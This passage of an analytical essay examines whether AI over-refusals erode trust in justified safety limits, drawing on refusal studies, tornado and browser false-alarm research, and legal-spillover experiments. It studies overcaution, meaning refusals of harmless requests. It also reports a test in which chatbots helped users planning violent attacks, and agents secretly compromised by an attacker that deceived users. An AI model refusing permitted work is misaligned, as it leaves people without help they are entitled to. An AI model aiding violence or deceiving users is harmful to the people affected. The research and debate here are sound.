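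The trust ratings offer limited reassurance. Participants gave their highest average trust score to software that was wrong on every ambiguous phrase, because they had no reliable way to tell that it was wrong. Since the ratings did not separate accurate software from inaccurate software, they might well also miss a mild loss of trust in software that stays silent. The groups were also small, with 108 valid participants divided among three.

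More importantly, this software withheld help only when a phrase was ambiguous, and the researchers had told participants that it sometimes could not reach a decision, so its behaviour resembles a justified refusal. To resemble an over-refusal, it would have had to withhold help on an obvious phrase, such as one asking for "lots of memory and ram". Papenmeier and colleagues left that case to future work.

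### Longer exposure

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens over weeks or months. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after people have used a system.

Most studies that follow people over repeated tasks look at wrong answers, not refusals. Kahr and colleagues had people make a series of legal decisions with AI advice and found that trust depended on the accuracy of the advice, the type of explanation and the timing of errors. Nahar and colleagues cite the same group's work for the idea that a run of successful interactions may make people more tolerant of later errors. If this holds for refusals, someone who has had months of good service might tolerate an over-refusal that would put off a new user. *Open Questions* describes another study, in which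 experts came to trust an AI system over time while recognising its imperfections, and the system's consistency was one factor in that trust. Safety filters may be inconsistent, since a small change of wording can decide whether a question gets through.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Bergen (2026) compared reliance on advisers that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. A helpful track record increased reliance on AI advisers more than on human ones. Bergen also warns that in many domains people get no feedback on whether advice was good, which can lead them to rely on AI too much.

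Users get more one-sided feedback on safety refusals than on advice. A user whose harmless question is blocked knows at once that the block was a mistake, but when the same filter stops an attack, only the attacker and perhaps the company find out. An ordinary user's experience of the filter may therefore consist entirely of errors, however well it works. With advice, the same user sees both the good and the bad and can weigh one against the other.

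A longer relationship can also make a refusal worse. Some of the people cited by Ni and Yang who used AI for emotional support called the safety interruptions "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and complained of having to "fight with AI to get empathy". Ni and Yang suggest that this could harm trust in AI. That is plausible, but the reports don't measure trust before and after the interruptions.

### When a refusal reassures

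Visible refusals could also increase trust, because they show that the system has limits and applies them. The clearest experimental support comes from a study of robots, *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025). Its 54 participants read ten short scenarios in which someone tells a robot to do something clearly risky. In one, a supervisor asks it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Each participant read one of three responses to each scenario. The robot either obeyed, refused and expressed concern that someone might get hurt, or refused and proposed a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly.

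On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust in the robot averaged 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it refused with an alternative. Some of this difference arose because the scenarios made the danger obvious and no reader wanted the robot to obey. The participants were mostly young people in Ukraine, and none of them read about a robot that refused a harmless order or one that simply said no. The experiment shows that when people can see why a machine should refuse, they trust it more for refusing.

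Kuzmenko and Shvai also state in their abstract that "over-refusal erodes trust". They did not test this on people. They built a simulation in which a robot receives safe and risky commands from an imaginary partner whose trust changes by a formula:

next trust = (1 − λ) × current trust + bonus for a safe outcome − penalty for a harmful outcome + bonus for an explanation

Here λ is the rate at which trust fades at each step. The formula contains no separate penalty for refusing a harmless command. In one comparison, a trained agent refused about 19 times per episode, and roughly a fifth of those refusals were unjustified. Simulated trust averaged 0.98 out of 1 for this agent and 0.16 for an agent that always obeyed. These numbers follow largely from how the researchers wrote the formula, so they are not evidence either way about human reactions to over-refusals.

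Warnings may have a similar reassuring effect. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with AI agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. They report that security warnings often increased users' trust in the agents, because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. But the agents were deceiving their users, and fewer than one in ten participants noticed. A visible safeguard can evidently raise trust in a product without making people better at judging danger.

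In their closing questions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "I feel reassured when AI systems acknowledge their limits instead of guessing", and another which said that refusing is more ethical than risking false information. The published averages were 3.72 and 4.12 out of 5. These probably indicate fairly strong agreement, but the paper labels both items as reverse-coded and does not make clear whether the averages come from before or after the scores were flipped. Both statements also concern honesty about the limits of a system's knowledge, and people may feel differently about a system that could answer but refuses.

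### The cost of failing to refuse

A system can also lose trust by refusing too little. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of ten leading chatbots. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the researchers posed as people planning violent attacks and planted clues to their intentions, such as racist remarks and incel terminology. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, including Perplexity, which helped every time, and Meta AI, which helped 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude actively discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

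According to slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), the help included where to buy weapons near a given place, which weapons were best for causing mass harm, and layouts of schools and political offices. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI also encouraged violence in seven cases. In one, it told a user to "use a gun" against a health insurance executive. The CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal".

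The test measured only what the chatbots did, not whether the results changed anyone's trust in them. It is also a poor measure of over-refusal, because a chatbot that refused every request would have earned a perfect score. But it shows what a genuine restriction is for, in terms hardly anyone would dispute, and it gives people a reason to value refusals, one they would never get from their own use of a chatbot.

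People can find chatbot restrictions both reassuring and irritating, perhaps because they learn about justified refusals mainly from the news, often when a system has failed to make one, and about over-refusals when their own questions are blocked. The same person could read about the CCDH's test and want stricter limits on chatbots, then be annoyed an hour later when a filter blocks a question about mould.

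Opinion polls on AI safety rules could help show which influence is stronger, since they measure public support, one of the three parts of trust in the limits. High support in a single poll would show that over-refusals had not destroyed it, but support might have been higher without them. To detect erosion, pollsters would need to ask the same people how often they had met over-refusals, and check whether those who had met the most were less willing to back the rules.

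## What false alarms teach people about warnings

Researchers have studied mistaken warnings for much longer than they have studied chatbots, measuring how people respond to false alarms from instruments, weather services and web browsers. They have looked mainly for the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. An over-refusal resembles a false alarm because in both cases a safeguard reacts to a danger that isn't there. This section first considers what a sensible user should conclude from a safeguard's mistakes, then turns to the research.

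### Why even a good filter looks wrong

As the earlier calculation showed, most of a filter's blocks are mistakes when attacks are rare. Even a large improvement may not change that. In this invented example, a filter screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The developer then cuts false positives by 85%, the reduction Anthropic reported for biology fallbacks, and the filter still catches the same 95 dangerous requests.

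| | Original filter | After the 85% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 9,999 | 1,500 |
| Mistaken blocks, as a share of all blocks | 99% | 94% |
| Chance of a block for a harmless request | 1 in 100 | 1 in 667 |

The improvement spares about 8,500 harmless requests, but nearly all the remaining blocks are mistakes. To bring mistakes down to half of all blocks, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than 95 harmless requests in the million, about a hundredth as many as at the start.

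An honest user sees only the mistaken blocks, so even a filter that wrongly flagged one request in a million would look wrong to her whenever it blocked her. She can learn from her own experience only how often the filter blocks her, and by that measure the 85% cut is a large improvement.

### What a user can infer from one refusal

Suppose a user thinks an AI system's limits are either sound, in which case they refuse 1% of harmless requests, or arbitrary, in which case they refuse 10%. She is 80% confident that they are sound. She then makes 20 harmless requests and the system refuses one. These numbers are also invented. The probability of that record under each kind of limit is:

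Sound limits: 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.165

Arbitrary limits: 20 × 0.10 × 0.90¹⁹ ≈ 0.270

She started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "sound". The record favours "arbitrary" by about 1.6 to 1, and dividing by 1.6 leaves about 2.4 to 1, so her confidence falls to about 71%.

A second user has the same record but forgets the 19 answers. A refusal is ten times as likely under arbitrary limits as under sound ones, so the refusal alone moves his odds that the limits are sound from 4:1 to 4:10, and his confidence falls to about 29%. Each forgotten answer was weak evidence, only 1.1 times as likely under sound limits, so it takes about 24 of them to cancel one refusal. Answers to ordinary questions are also easy to forget.

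| Refusals in 20 harmless requests | Confidence if the user counts the answers | Confidence if the user forgets them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 80% |
| One | 71% | 29% |
| Two | 18% | 4% |

After one over-refusal, most of the lost trust comes from users forgetting the answers they did get. After two, even a careful user who remembers those answers has lost most of her confidence, without making any error in reasoning. The argument that over-refusals erode trust is therefore strongest for people who encounter them often.

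This conclusion depends on how often the user expects sound limits to refuse harmless requests. A biologist's harmless questions can closely resemble dangerous ones, so even a well-designed limit might refuse 10% of them. If she knows that, a refusal is as likely under a sound limit as under an arbitrary one and shouldn't change her mind. If she assumes that a sound limit would rarely affect her, she will conclude that the limit is arbitrary. Developers could help such users judge limits better by publishing expected rates of mistaken refusals for particular fields.

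The calculation also treats each request as independent. If a user rewords the same question five times and is refused each time, those refusals are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Real people may not update in either of these ways. A user who reasoned as in this example would have lost nearly all confidence after the four refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, but participants' overall ratings hardly changed. However, those participants had no safety limit to judge.

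### Why a screenshot is weaker evidence

Someone who sees another person's refusal online learns much less about a system's limits than someone whose own request is refused. Suppose a popular system receives 10 million harmless requests a day. It would refuse 100,000 of them if its limits were sound and a million if they were arbitrary. Either way, some refusals will be ridiculous and somebody will almost certainly post one. A reader who was 80% confident that the limits were sound should therefore still be about 80% confident after seeing the screenshot. If he treats it like a refusal of his own request, his confidence falls to 29%.

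A refusal that users encounter themselves is better evidence of how often a system over-refuses than one they see in a viral screenshot. The first comes from the small set of requests they made, while the second was chosen from an enormous number because it was absurd. More screenshots add little evidence, since there would be plenty to post even if over-refusals were rare. A system that received 10 million harmless requests a day and refused one in 10,000 would still produce 1,000 over-refusals daily.

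A screenshot shows that a particular mistake is possible, and it may show what kind of mistake the filter makes, such as reacting to a single word. To judge how often such mistakes happen, the reader also needs to know how many requests the system answered. A systematic test provides that number, as does a friend who reports that the system refused two of her last 50 questions.

### Compliance and reliance

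Engineers distinguish two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance and missed dangers should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on a drifting target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures and pressing a key when one occurred.

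One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm prone to false alarms, and one had an alarm prone to misses. Half of the 80 trials had a real failure. The alarm prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded 32 times when nothing had failed. The alarm prone to misses caught only eight failures and never sounded falsely. Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

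| Alarm | Seconds to respond to a failure | Seconds to respond after a true alarm | Accuracy in detecting failures (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | n/a | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.04 |

The false alarms made people slower and less accurate than they were with no alarm. But participants still paid attention to the alarm, agreeing with 93% of true alarms and wrongly agreeing with 35% of false ones. Dixon and colleagues think people were slower because they checked the gauge before responding.

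Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes similar hesitation in Carnation, Washington, after repeated false evacuation alarms. One resident said that next time she would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time it sounded and found that nobody else was coming.

The false alarms also reduced reliance, even though the alarm never missed a failure. Participants could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent, but they tracked the target with the joystick significantly worse than people with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. People whose alarm was prone to misses responded to true alarms as fast as anyone, so misses did not have the same double effect.

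Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may see the whole system as error-prone. If so, the result resembles spillover, because one kind of mistake damaged trust in something the system did perfectly. They also suggest that the frequent alarms may simply have distracted people. Each group had only about eight people. The experiment also tested two aspects of the same device, whereas the argument about AI concerns spillover from one restriction to another.

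For an AI system, compliance would mean accepting a refusal, and reliance would mean trusting the answers the system does give. Nahar and colleagues found no significant loss of trust in the answers after refusals, so the damage to reliance may not carry over to AI systems. Dixon and colleagues' participants could also check the gauge, whereas few users can check whether a refused answer would have been dangerous.

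### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so a strong cry-wolf effect should be visible there if it exists. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that many weather-safety professionals believe the effect exists, and cites Breznitz's 1984 work on the idea that too many warnings make people complacent. The paper also reports that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

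Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes in the United States from 1986 onwards killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The analysis controlled for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning, among other things. It could not show what people did when they heard the warning, so some other difference between these areas may explain part of the result.

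Trainor and colleagues surveyed residents within a month of a tornado warning and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. Their estimate implies that the odds of taking action were roughly 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher. They urge caution about the finding, partly because residents seemed unaware of the ratio. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas.

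By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. The finding came from surveys of about 4,000 adults across 12 southeastern states. An average of 87% to 88% of warnings in their counties had been false, but participants' average estimate was 39%. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each percentage point in their estimate.

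The causation in that last result may be reversed, since people who take shelter at every warning have more reason to notice when no tornado comes. The disagreement over actual false-alarm ratios is harder to explain. Lim and colleagues had a large sample, and their margins of error rule out an effect as big as the one Trainor and colleagues found. Participants in the Lim study may have been recalling much older tornadoes, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation to study. Neither difference clearly explains the conflict.

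Participants also told Lim and colleagues how a false alarm would affect them. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of them and 55% said they would look for more information before acting. Some people must have agreed with more than one statement, so being more critical of a warning is evidently compatible with taking it seriously. Wanting more information also fits the checking in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

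*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust had weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. The argument about AI requires a similar sequence, in which mistakes lead to distrust of an institution and distrust changes behaviour, though the behaviour in this study was hypothetical. Because missed tornadoes also lowered trust, a developer who loosens a filter to win back trust could lose some of it when the filter lets something dangerous through.

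*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory task in which people used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. The researchers varied how many false alarms participants saw. The experiment produced a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). However, Lim and colleagues report that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. If over-refusals work the same way, a developer who made a filter somewhat more accurate might see little immediate change in how users treat it.

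Giving people the probability of freezing made them more likely to trust the warnings and comply. An AI system could similarly tell a user that most people who ask such questions are harmless, and that it blocks the question because the rare exception could be disastrous. None of these experiments tested such a notice, but it would at least be more accurate than implying that the user is dangerous.

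### Relief and blame

Lim and colleagues found that after a tornado warning proved false, people's relief was 1.63 points higher than during the warning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their gratitude was 1.38 points higher. Anger did not change significantly. A user who gets an over-refusal has no such relief, because she was never afraid of her own question and still doesn't have an answer. Tornado research may therefore underestimate how much over-refusals irritate people, and perhaps how much they damage trust.

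People also distinguish between kinds of false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define the term, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some suspected that the authorities had lied. A similar distinction could apply to refusals. A biologist may forgive a block on a vaccine question that overlaps with weapons research but resent a block on a question about a balanced diet. Trainor and colleagues' data don't establish whether this distinction affects how people judge warnings, because residents who defined false alarms as unjustified warnings reported more of them in a simple correlation but fewer in the full regression.

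Existing trust may also affect how many false alarms people notice. In the same study, residents who trusted their local weather providers more reported fewer false alarms. Similarly, someone who already distrusts an AI company may remember more of its mistakes. If a survey found that people who reported more over-refusals were less supportive of AI safety rules, that would not show that the over-refusals caused the distrust. Surveying the same people repeatedly could help by showing whether their reports of over-refusals or their support for the rules changed first.

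### Browser warnings

Web browsers warn people about suspicious sites but often let them continue anyway. The share of users who continue is the clickthrough rate. It measures behaviour more directly than a survey can, and researchers can use it to compare warnings that are nearly always right with warnings that are often wrong.

In *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), an early laboratory study, most of the 100 participants clicked through SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the server is just badly configured. Participants saw the warnings while looking up information. Depending on the browser, 55% to 90% clicked through on their bank's website and 60% to 100% on a university library's.

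*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) later recorded how people responded to more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through 33% of SSL warnings in Firefox, well below the laboratory rate for a similar Firefox warning. In another laboratory study that the paper describes, over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The setting may also have influenced participants in the refusal experiments that gave them ready-made questions.

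The field data partly fit the cry-wolf effect. Malware and phishing warnings came from a list that was almost never wrong, and users clicked through only about a tenth of them in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. They clicked through SSL warnings, which are much more often false, at higher rates in both browsers. But the SSL rate in Chrome was 70.2%, more than double the rate in Firefox. The underlying problem was the same, so much of this gap probably came from how the browsers presented it.

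Firefox required three clicks to continue, while Chrome required one. Firefox also remembered the user's decision by default and did not repeat the warning for the same site and certificate, whereas Chrome showed it every time. Remembering the decision spares people repeated false alarms. It also keeps their repeated clickthroughs out of the statistics, so the difference in clickthrough rates probably exaggerates the difference in attention. Akhawe and Felt still found that users paid less attention when warnings were more frequent. An AI system could similarly remember that a user has a legitimate reason for a certain kind of request. Anthropic's separate access to Mythos for approved organisations is a rough version of this.

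Technically skilled users seemed to ignore warnings more often than others did, although Akhawe and Felt had to infer skill from signs such as using a test version of the browser. Skill could make people overconfident or help them recognise false alarms. If the same pattern holds for AI, programmers and security researchers, who trigger the cybersecurity filters more than most people, may also be the quickest to dismiss them.

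### A block works without belief

A warning protects people only if they heed it, whereas a refusal withholds the answer even from people who think the limit is absurd. If every user of the invented filter decided that its blocks were worthless and gave up on the blocked requests, the filter would still stop the same 95 dangerous requests. The cry-wolf effect therefore cannot weaken a refusal the way it weakens a tornado siren, which is the main reason not to apply the alarm research directly to AI.

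According to Akhawe and Felt, a browser that is certain of an attack shows an error page the user cannot bypass. If the alarm might be false, it shows a warning and lets the user decide. AI developers often block requests even when the danger is uncertain. One justification is that someone who ignores a browser warning mostly risks her own accounts and computer, while someone who obtains instructions for a biological weapon puts other people at risk. A "continue anyway" button also would not stop the few people the restriction is meant for.

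An honest user cannot correct the filter's mistake. A Firefox user who recognises a false alarm loses a few seconds, but a biologist who recognises an over-refusal may never get the answer. She may therefore resent a mistaken block more than a mistaken warning, although none of these studies compared the two.

Belief in a limit still matters when people can get around it or oppose it. An honest user who gets past a refusal by rewording a harmless question does no direct harm, unlike a resident who ignores a real tornado warning, but she may publish a method that an attacker can use. The alarm studies measured response times, sheltering and clicks, and did not examine anything comparable. They also don't show whether people who had stopped heeding an alarm wanted the authorities to switch it off.

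The cry-wolf effect could apply more directly to any staff who review the requests a filter flags. In the invented example, a reviewer would read about 105 harmless requests for every dangerous one, or about 16 after the 85% cut. Dixon and colleagues' participants had fewer false alarms than true ones, yet they took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as people whose alarm was never wrong.

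## Whether one pointless rule weakens respect for others

False alarms can make people slower to respond to the same alarm. Over-refusals undermine genuine restrictions only if disrespect spreads further, from a limit that looks silly to a different one that is justified. Lawyers have long claimed that this happens with laws. In 1975 the legal scholar Lawrence Friedman noted the common view that Prohibition had brought the whole American legal system into disrepute, and asked how far such disillusionment spreads. In *Flouting the Law*, Nadler (2005) reported finding no earlier experiments that tested the idea and described three of her own.

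### Unjust laws and petty offences

In Nadler's first experiment, 98 students read six newspaper stories, three of which described real or proposed laws on seizing property, taxing the middle class and letting landlords search tenants' homes. One group read versions that stressed the benefits of these laws, and the other read versions that stressed the harm. A different experimenter then ran what looked like a separate study, asking the students how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as speeding, copying software illegally and eating something in a grocery store without paying.

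Students who had read about unjust laws said they were more likely to break unrelated laws than the other group did, by 0.41 standard deviations. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read about unjust laws would report greater willingness about 61% of the time. The result barely reached statistical significance, and with a sample this small the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 standard deviations.

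Saying that you might break a law is easier than breaking it, so Nadler next used mock jurors. Participants learned about a real case in which a young man saw his friend restrain a seven-year-old girl, walked away, and did nothing while the friend murdered her. Some read that the man went unpunished, and others read that he spent a year in prison. Nadler wrote both endings for the study but presented them as news. All the participants then judged a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping cart and faced life in prison under a "three strikes" law. The judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so Nadler counted each "not guilty" as a refusal to follow the law.

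| What participants had read | "Not guilty" among students | "Not guilty" among online adults |
|---|---|---|
| The man went unpunished | 43% | 39% |
| Nothing about the case | 40% | 24% |
| The man went to prison for a year | 41% | 16% |

The 228 students showed no overall effect. When Nadler separated them by sex, the women moved in the direction she had predicted and the men in the opposite direction. She repeated the experiment with 149 adults recruited online and found an effect in both sexes. Neither those who read about the just outcome nor those who read about the unjust one gave significantly different verdicts from a comparison group of adults who had read nothing about the case. But those who read about the unpunished man rated the thief significantly less guilty than the comparison group did, which suggests that the injustice changed people's judgement more than the just outcome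 did.

But a "not guilty" vote may not express contempt for the law. Someone who has just read that a man went free after abandoning a child may find life imprisonment for a shopping cart even harder to accept. That juror is comparing two punishments and might respect speed limits as much as before.

### Missing pens and lucky coins

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, measured actual behaviour. They asked students for their views on abortion, and a week later had them read about a doctor on trial for performing an illegal late-term abortion. They varied the verdict and whether the trial was fair. They had numbered the students' pens in invisible ink to track who failed to return one.

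| Verdict | Pens taken by students with a strong moral commitment to legal abortion | Pens taken by students without a strong moral commitment on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 25% | 4% |
| Not guilty | 0% | 15% |

The pattern fits spillover, since the students most likely to keep a pen were those whose moral convictions the verdict had violated. But the percentages and test results imply that only 11 of the 115 students analysed kept a pen, and that the top row represents three of 12 students and one of 28.

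In a second study, 106 adults wrote about someone else's immoral act that had made them angry, a time they got angry because they couldn't get a task done, or a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn up to $2 extra. Tails was reported by 76% of the people who had recalled an immoral act, 63% of those who had recalled a frustrating task and 61% of those who had described a Tuesday. Only the first figure was significantly above the 50% expected from honest reporting.

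Mullen and Nadler conclude that moral violations increase cheating and that anger alone does not. But they compared each group with chance, not with the other groups. Comparing the first group directly with the Tuesday group (19 of 25 people against 26 of 43) gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be luck.

The frustrated group is the most relevant here because being unable to finish a task is very similar to being over-refused. Its members reported tails about as often as people who had described a Tuesday. If over-refusals merely annoy users, this is modest evidence against spillover. Users who think a refusal wronged them, for instance by treating them as criminals, may be closer to the group that recalled an immoral act.

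### When people stop taking the law's word for it

Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility of Injustice*, came closer to measuring trust in the limits. They asked people whether they would report violations and correct their own mistakes, and whether they would conclude that something was wrong because the law punished it.

In their first study of this issue, 59 adults answered the questions on a scale from 1 to 9, then chose sentences for seven real crimes. The researchers revealed the actual sentences, five far harsher than most people wanted and two far more lenient. Participants then answered again, imagining they lived under a legal system that had produced all seven sentences. Average agreement across eight questions fell from 6.2 to 5.3. Four other questions showed no change, and the researchers did not analyse them further.

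People who are asked the same questions twice may guess which answer the researcher wants. In the second study, 207 new participants therefore answered only once, after seeing either the unjust sentences or a set much closer to what most people thought fair.

| Statement | After fairer sentences | After unjust sentences |
|---|---|---|
| This system would have credibility with its citizens | 5.96 | 3.44 |
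| A life sentence means the crime must have been heinous | 6.59 | 5.35 |
| A long sentence for a financial manoeuvre means it must be wrong | 5.16 | 4.34 |
| I would hand in a gun I found in an alley | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| I would go back and pay a gas station I had forgotten to pay | 6.63 | 5.63 |
| Average of the eight main questions | 5.75 | 5.06 |

The system's credibility fell by 2.5 points, but people's willingness to defer to it and cooperate with it fell by only 0.7. Six of the eight differences were significant on one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-tailed tests. Some of the fall may reflect caution, since Robinson and colleagues suggest that people might avoid returning to the gas station because they fear what an unjust system would do to them.

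The second and third statements in the table have a close parallel in AI. A user who trusts a system's limits may take a refusal as a sign that her question touches on something dangerous. After seeing enough absurd refusals, she may stop drawing that conclusion.

Robinson and colleagues expect lost credibility to matter most in borderline cases, because people know murder is wrong without a law against it. Similarly, hardly anyone relies on a chatbot to learn that nerve agents are dangerous, so users could keep believing in the restriction on them despite many silly refusals. The risk is greater for restrictions whose purpose is not obvious, such as one on a laboratory technique that sounds routine, because the user has to trust the developer that the technique is dangerous.

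They also argue, drawing on research into how reputations form, that people forgive accidental injustices more readily than planned ones. A user might excuse a block as a glitch, then resent it on learning that the developer had deliberately set its filters to catch harmless requests like hers. Or she might find a deliberate safety margin more reasonable than a glitch if the developer explained its purpose. These experiments didn't test either reaction.

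### How far the legal evidence goes

Two of the studies were partly replications. Nadler found an effect in her online experiment that she had not found in her student experiment, and Robinson and colleagues found a similar pattern after changing the design. Overall, the evidence favours a small spillover, at least right after people have read about serious injustices. All the experiments measured the effect within a single session, and it might fade by the next day or grow with repeated exposure.

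Other researchers dispute how much this matters. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, ran seven sets of studies that they saw as undermining the case for basing punishment on ordinary people's sense of justice. The studies examined, among other things, whether dissatisfaction with the law leads people to break it and how long the dissatisfaction lasts. After Robinson and two co-authors criticised this work, Slobogin (2014), in *Empirical Desert and Preventive Justice*, said the remaining disagreement was about how much benefit basing punishment on these intuitions would bring. Robinson and Holcomb later conceded that the approach has weaknesses, though not the ones its critics claim, and argued that every alternative is worse. Their argument may give a legislature good reason to adopt the approach, but it isn't evidence that spillover is large.

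The injustices in these experiments were also much graver than a refused homework question, though over-refusals could make up for that through repetition.

### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) is an influential account of obedience. As Nadler summarises it, two beliefs predicted whether people complied with everyday laws, such as those on littering and parking: that the forbidden act was wrong, and that the law in general deserves respect and obedience. Tyler calls the second belief legitimacy. People who see an authority as legitimate will often obey a rule they disagree with.

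In Tyler's account, authorities earn legitimacy largely through fair procedure, which includes giving reasons, letting people explain their side, and treating similar cases alike. Someone who loses after a fair hearing is more willing to accept the result, because the hearing is a sign that the authority acted in good faith. Fair procedure could therefore stop a decision that people dislike from weakening their respect for other rules.

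AI refusals often fall short on all three counts. A classifier may return only an error, the user usually has nobody to appeal to, and a small change of wording can reverse the outcome. Giving reasons seems to help, since people who received a brief explanation in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had a less negative view of AI refusals in general. Anthropic's separate access for approved organisations also gives some users a kind of hearing, but it doesn't help a student with one question.

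Fair procedure may matter less to people with strong moral convictions. Mullen and Nadler found that students with strong convictions about abortion accepted or rejected the verdict according to whether it matched those convictions, and the fairness of the trial made no significant difference. Most people probably don't have a moral conviction about whether a chatbot should answer their chemistry question, so Tyler's account may describe them well. But an appeals form is unlikely to persuade someone who believes on principle that nobody should restrict information.

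In *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, Bowers and Robinson distinguish legitimacy from moral credibility, which is a reputation for reaching just results. They think a legal system should pursue both, but put credibility first in the rare cases when it must choose. For an AI developer, that would mean reducing over-refusals before improving how the system explains them.

### Reactance

People may also resist a refusal because they dislike losing a freedom. The American psychologist Jack Brehm named this response reactance in the 1960s. People who lose a choice they thought was theirs feel an urge to get it back, and the forbidden option often becomes more attractive to them. If an AI refuses a teacher's chemistry question, she may want the answer more than she did before she asked.

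Reactance and spillover have different causes and lead to different predictions, but reactance is easy to mistake for spillover because both can make a user angry, defiant and keen to try another system.

| | Reactance | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Losing an expected freedom, even for a good reason | Judging a rule pointless or unjust |
| Main target | The blocked answer | Other limits from the same authority |
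| Effect of getting the answer elsewhere | The urge should largely pass | The disrespect should remain |
| Effect on support for weapons limits | Little, unless the refusal seems to threaten other freedoms | Support should fall |

Researchers could separate reactance from spillover by refusing to answer a harmless question, giving half the participants the answer from another source, and then asking everyone about an unrelated restriction. Support for that restriction would favor reactance if it recovered among the people who got the answer, and spillover if it stayed low in both groups.

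If the main problem is reactance, the resentment people feel when their freedom is restricted, then correct refusals will provoke it too, and developers can only partly fix it by making filters more accurate. Offering a useful alternative answer might help more, because it restores some of that freedom.

### When disrespect should spread

A pointless rule probably weakens respect for other rules most when people have reason to treat them all as one. They are more likely to do so if a single authority sets all the rules, gives the same reason for each, and doesn't indicate which are more serious. People can more easily reject one rule and still respect another if the two come from different bodies, protect against visibly different harms or carry different penalties.

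Suppose a user starts out 80% confident that a system's biology filter is sensible and equally confident in its limit on weapons. After several absurd refusals, her confidence in the biology filter falls to 20%. Her confidence in the weapons limit should now depend on how likely she thinks it is that the same judgement lies behind both.

| Chance that one judgement lies behind both limits | Her confidence in the weapons limit |
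|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out anything she knows about weapons from other sources. If she already has good independent reasons to think the weapons limit is necessary, the fall should be smaller.

Which restrictions count as "the same rule" also depends on the user, and may not match the developer's categories. In *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, researchers first measured whether people saw two situations as governed by different norms, then varied how similar the norms were when showing people someone else breaking one. A similar test for AI would begin by asking users which restrictions they think belong together.

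Nadler's first experiment suggests that a difference in subject only partly protects one rule from disrespect for another. Reading about a law on seizing property seemed to affect people's willingness to copy software, though the two are unrelated. People may have thought of both as "the law", just as users may think of every refusal as "the safety rules".

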